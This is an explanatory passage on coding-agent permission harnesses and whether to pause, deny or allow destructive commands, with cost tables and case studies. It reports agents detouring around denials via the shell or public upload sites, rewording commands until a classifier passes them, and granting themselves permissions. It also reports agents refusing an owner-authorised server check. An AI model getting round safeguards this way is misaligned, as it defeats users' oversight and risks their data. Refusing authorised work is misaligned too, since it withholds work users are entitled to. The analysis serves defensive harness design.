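The assumption about legitimate commands makes little difference. If reviewers wrongly reject 0.4% of them, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's test, pausing takes an extra 0.04 minutes. Agents also sometimes fail to carry out approved actions. In an experiment in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), they completed 293 of 300. One agent cancelled the first of two items and then asked again about the second, which the user had already approved. At 10 minutes each, the seven failures add about a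 quarter of a minute per approval.

Averages can mislead when the loss is very large. In the model, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 hours of work counts the same as the certain loss of one hour. A small company that would not survive losing its customer database should start denying commands well below the threshold. Some losses, such as the exposure of medical records, can't be measured in hours.

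### Overnight runs

Many agents now run unattended. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished pull requests to review in the morning. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

Suppose an agent reaches an unrecoverable command at 11 p.m. and the user returns at 7 a.m. If the agent waits, *c* is 480 minutes instead of half a minute. If the agent can get on with other work after a denial, *V* is still about 10 minutes, so denying wastes less time than pausing, whatever the size of the possible loss. Denying is also better than allowing when the loss would exceed about 167 hours if one command in 1,000 is harmful, or about three hours if one in 20 is.

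If all the remaining work depends on the command, a denial also loses the night, and *V* rises to about 490 minutes. Pausing and denying then lose the same eight hours, so the threshold returns to about 183 hours with the weaker reviewer.

A harness can avoid much of the waiting by holding only the command and letting the agent do other work. CoAgent similarly delays an irreversible call until earlier agents have finished. But the files may have changed by the time the user reviews the command in the morning, and a user who finds 30 held commands may approve them all without checking each one.

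The rules in *rules.rs*, part of the small open-source gate kintsugi_core, hold a command they class as catastrophic for the user in attended mode and deny it in unattended mode. The reason given in a code comment is that people can recover from a false alarm but not from a missed catastrophe. The rules also hold or deny any command they don't recognise as safe, so unattended mode also blocks many harmless commands.

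### What happens after a denial

Claude Code's auto mode uses what Anthropic calls deny-and-continue. The harness returns the refusal as the result of the tool call and tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A false alarm then usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session, which keeps *V* low.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code hands the decision to the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total, and users can't change either limit. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 reviewed actions, so most sessions should never reach the total limit through false alarms alone. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the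 user's systems.

The limits also matter for dangerous commands, because each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it misses 17% of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent, at least one of three attempts gets through 43% of the time. The classifier will probably repeat its verdict on similar commands, so the true figure is likely to be lower.

When no user was present, Claude Code originally ended the run at these limits, as Anthropic described in March 2026. Anthropic has since changed this design so that the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. A few false alarms therefore no longer end an overnight run, but an agent pursuing a bad idea can keep proposing versions of it throughout the run.

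Some hard denials come from the classifier instead of a deny rule. Anthropic says the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even at the user's request, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier can miss a leak, so a deny rule is more dependable for any command that a rule can describe. A deny rule also lasts longer than an instruction in the chat. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes, but Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation.

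Some systems automatically grant a permission after denying it. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, lists several ways to handle a denial. The agent can suggest a workaround or ask the user how to proceed. A model can identify the missing permission and ask the user to approve it. The model can also grant the permission itself, while the agent retries until the action succeeds. With this last option, the denial only delays the action, and an attacker who can influence the model can obtain the permission.

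### Hard denial as a request for consent

Users can get past almost any hard denial by opening a terminal and running the command themselves. omamori, a guard for agents' shell commands, lets the user but not the agent lift a denial. Its seven built-in rules stay on even if an agent edits the settings file to disable them, but the user can run an override command for legitimate use.

A hard denial resembles a pause in that the user still decides whether the command runs, but allowing it takes minutes instead of a keystroke. The extra effort may help because the user can no longer approve the command with a reflexive click. How much it helps depends on how often users still run harmful commands after the harness refuses them.

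Suppose users run half of the refused harmful commands themselves. Denial then stops only 50% of the harm, and in the first example with the weaker reviewer, the threshold rises from 183 hours to about 434. If users ran 86.4% of them, the share that the testers approved, denial would give no more protection than a prompt and would take more time. No experiment with coding agents seems to have measured how often users run refused commands.

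Denying a command could turn out worse than pausing it if the user then runs it by hand. After a denial, an agent can end its turn by giving the user the command to paste into their own terminal, which has no sandbox or deny rules and doesn't save a copy of what the command will change. A harness that expects users to do this could instead pause the command, show them its target, and save whatever it can before the command runs.

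### Device writes, formatting and the home directory

The defaults below apply when the user has added no rules. They come from Anthropic's documentation as of autumn 2026, the source code of two small open-source projects, and the spring 2026 descriptions of Codex's sandbox.

| Harness and mode | Writing directly to a disk, or formatting it | Deleting the home directory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual or `acceptEdits` | asks the user | asks the user |
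| Claude Code, auto | classifier decides | classifier decides |
| Claude Code, `dontAsk` | denies | denies |
| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | runs it | asks the user |
| Codex, default sandbox | blocks it, then offers to rerun it outside | blocks it outside the project, then offers to rerun it |
| *shell_risk.rs* | denies | asks for approval |
| kintsugi_core, user present | waits for the user | waits for the user |
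| kintsugi_core, nobody present | denies | denies |

The `bypassPermissions` row looks inconsistent because Anthropic's list of actions that no mode approves automatically includes deleting the home directory but not formatting a disk. However, Claude Code refuses to start in this mode with administrator rights on Linux or macOS unless it recognises a sandbox. An ordinary account usually can't write to a disk directly, so the omission matters mainly where commands can obtain administrator rights without a password.

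Claude Code treats the same deletion differently in PowerShell, Microsoft's shell. It denies any `Remove-Item` command that targets the home directory, in every mode and without asking. It also denies any `Remove-Item` whose target ends in a wildcard, such as `build\*`. The wildcard rule will block many harmless clean-ups, but *V* is small because the agent can name the exact files or folder instead.

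*shell_risk.rs* blocks the deletion of system folders but not of the home directory, which holds nothing of value in the disposable sandbox where it runs. On a laptop, the same rules would block the deletion of system files, which the user can reinstall, but would only require approval to delete irreplaceable files in the home directory.

A newer version of the grith page, grith's *Destructive action*, describes a rule that also considers the target. The rule always denies formatting. It denies other destructive operations if they target a production system and holds them for review otherwise. Limited, recoverable work passes without a penalty. This fits the cost model, since *L* is much larger in production, but grith has to identify the production system correctly.

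Users can set stricter rules themselves. For example, the UT Austin instructor's deny rules cover disk writes, formatting, deletion of the home directory and forced pushes. Such rules make sense for someone who almost never wants an agent to do these things, because the denials will rarely interfere with their work.

### When the agent tries another route

The cost model assumes that a denied action doesn't happen. But an agent pursuing a goal may treat a denial like any other failed step and try another way. For example, Zhong and colleagues report cases where agents turned to the shell after the harness blocked a built-in tool.

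*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) illustrates the problem using the example of an agent that has to scan a file and check its authorisation before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent can still finish the job by finding another scanner, which keeps the protection, or by uploading the file without an equivalent check. Anthropic reports a similar incident from its own use, in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user.

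Other evidence suggests that agents often accept a clear refusal. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* reports an experiment in which none of 300 denied actions took place, so the true rate at which denied actions take place is probably below about 1% for similar tasks. But the tasks included things like changing delivery addresses, where an agent has few other ways to get the same result, while a shell offers many.

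Agents can be too obedient. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to do a harmless check of the free space on a server that displayed a notice against access by agents. The login worked, but Claude Code agents declined even when they read in their prompt that the owner had authorised the check, because they gave the server's notice more weight. If the owner really had authorised it, declining caused the loss *V* that comes from refusing a legitimate command.

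Explaining a refusal seems to help somewhat. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compares bare denials with denials that tell the agent which requirement it hasn't met. Explanations reduced the small model Qwen3.5-2B's blocked calls from 271 for 141 different actions (about 1.9 per action) to 144 for 104 (about 1.4 per action). Across all five models, the share of denied actions that agents later completed properly, for example after getting the user's confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance.

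Since version 2.1.208, Claude Code in most sessions no longer tells the agent why a command was denied, only that it was "Blocked by classifier". This makes it harder for the agent to reword a bad command until it passes, but also harder to find a safe alternative.

*APPA* (2026) proposes a refusal that lists every way to proceed that the policy permits. In its example, an agent reads a customer ticket meant only for internal staff and then tries to file a public report on GitHub. One option listed in the refusal is to remove the confidential parts first. The agent or an authorised person may choose one option or none. An approval covers only the exact call it was given for, not later ones.

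How detours affect the choice between pausing and denying depends on whether agents also take them after a person rejects a command. If a quarter of refused harmful actions happen anyway by another route, whether the refusal was automatic or came from a person, the 183-hour threshold rises to 244 hours. But a user who rejects a command can also stop the agent, so detours may follow only automatic denials. In that case, denial prevents 75% of the harm and the stronger reviewer prevents 89%, so pausing is better than denying for any loss large enough to matter.

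Denial is therefore much stronger when something outside the agent enforces it. A sandbox that hides the disk devices, or a login that can't change the production database, blocks every route to the same damage.

### Four commands

The following table applies the model to four kinds of command, assuming an interruption takes half a minute. The probabilities and losses are invented. Bold marks the response with the lowest expected loss in each row.

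| Command | p | L | V | Allow | Pause, h = 0.136 | Pause, h = 0.89 | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format a disk at the user's request | 0.01 | 100 hours | 3 min | 60 | 52.3 | 7.1 | **3.0** |
| Forced push after a vague request | 0.05 | 8 hours | 10 min | 24 | 21.2 | **3.1** | 9.5 |
| Forced push that the user asked for by name | 0.001 | 8 hours | 10 min | **0.5** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
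| Delete an untracked folder, no copy | 0.05 | 100 hours | 10 min | 300 | 259.7 | 33.5 | **9.5** |
| The same, with a complete copy | 0.05 | 5 min | 10 min | **0.3** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Read a private key | 0.05 | 4 hours | 1 min | 12 | 10.9 | 1.8 | **1.0** |

The disk format does harm if it targets the wrong disk. Denial is the better choice because the user needs only about three minutes to run the command personally. Pausing would be better only if the reviewer caught at least about 96% of the mistakes. A prompt that showed "64 GB removable card" instead of `/dev/sdb` would help, but it is unknown whether it would raise the catch rate that far. Someone who prepares 50 cards a day would find repeated denials unbearable and would do better with a tool that can write only to removable cards. Inside a virtual machine with a saved disk, the harness can run the command without asking.

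How to handle a forced push to a shared branch depends mostly on what the user asked for. If the request was "clean up the PR", a good reviewer should check the command before it runs. If the only reviewer available is as weak as the testers, denying the command is better. If the user explicitly asked for a forced push to that branch, asking again adds little. Claude Code's auto mode blocks forced pushes by default, though the user can approve a retry.

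The harness can also reduce the loss by downloading the branch's current commits and keeping a reference to them before the push. Someone can then restore them later, although colleagues may have pulled the bad version in the meantime. Protecting the branch on the server is a firmer block, because the server then rejects the push whatever the harness allows.

A backup makes the most difference to whether a command should be paused or denied when that command deletes an untracked folder outside the project. doover, an open-source add-on for Claude Code, saves a copy of the affected paths before a recognised deletion runs, wherever they are on the disk, and never blocks a command. Once a complete copy exists, even a wrong deletion can be undone in a few minutes, so there is little reason to pause or deny it.

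The copy has to be complete, though. By default, doover limits each snapshot to 5 GiB and five seconds. The size limit allows about 1,300 photos of 4 MB each, so a large photo collection would exceed it. If a script performs the deletion, doover saves only the working directory, so the folder outside has no copy. A harness could use the same check, running the deletion if the snapshot is complete and denying it otherwise. doover also keeps its copies on the same disk and for only seven days by default, so a user who notices the loss two weeks later can't recover the folder from them.

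Denying an agent permission to read a private key rarely blocks its work. If the agent needs to log in to a server, a helper program such as `ssh-agent` can hold the key and complete the login without revealing it to the model. The denial should therefore cover reading the key's contents, but not every command that uses the key.

In auto mode, Claude Code prompts the user once to decide whether its file tools may keep reading outside the working directories. If the user agrees, later reads run without a prompt, so login keys need their own deny rule. The UT Austin course recommends one for the folder that holds them. The rule doesn't apply to programs started through the shell, so the user also needs a sandbox without access to that folder.
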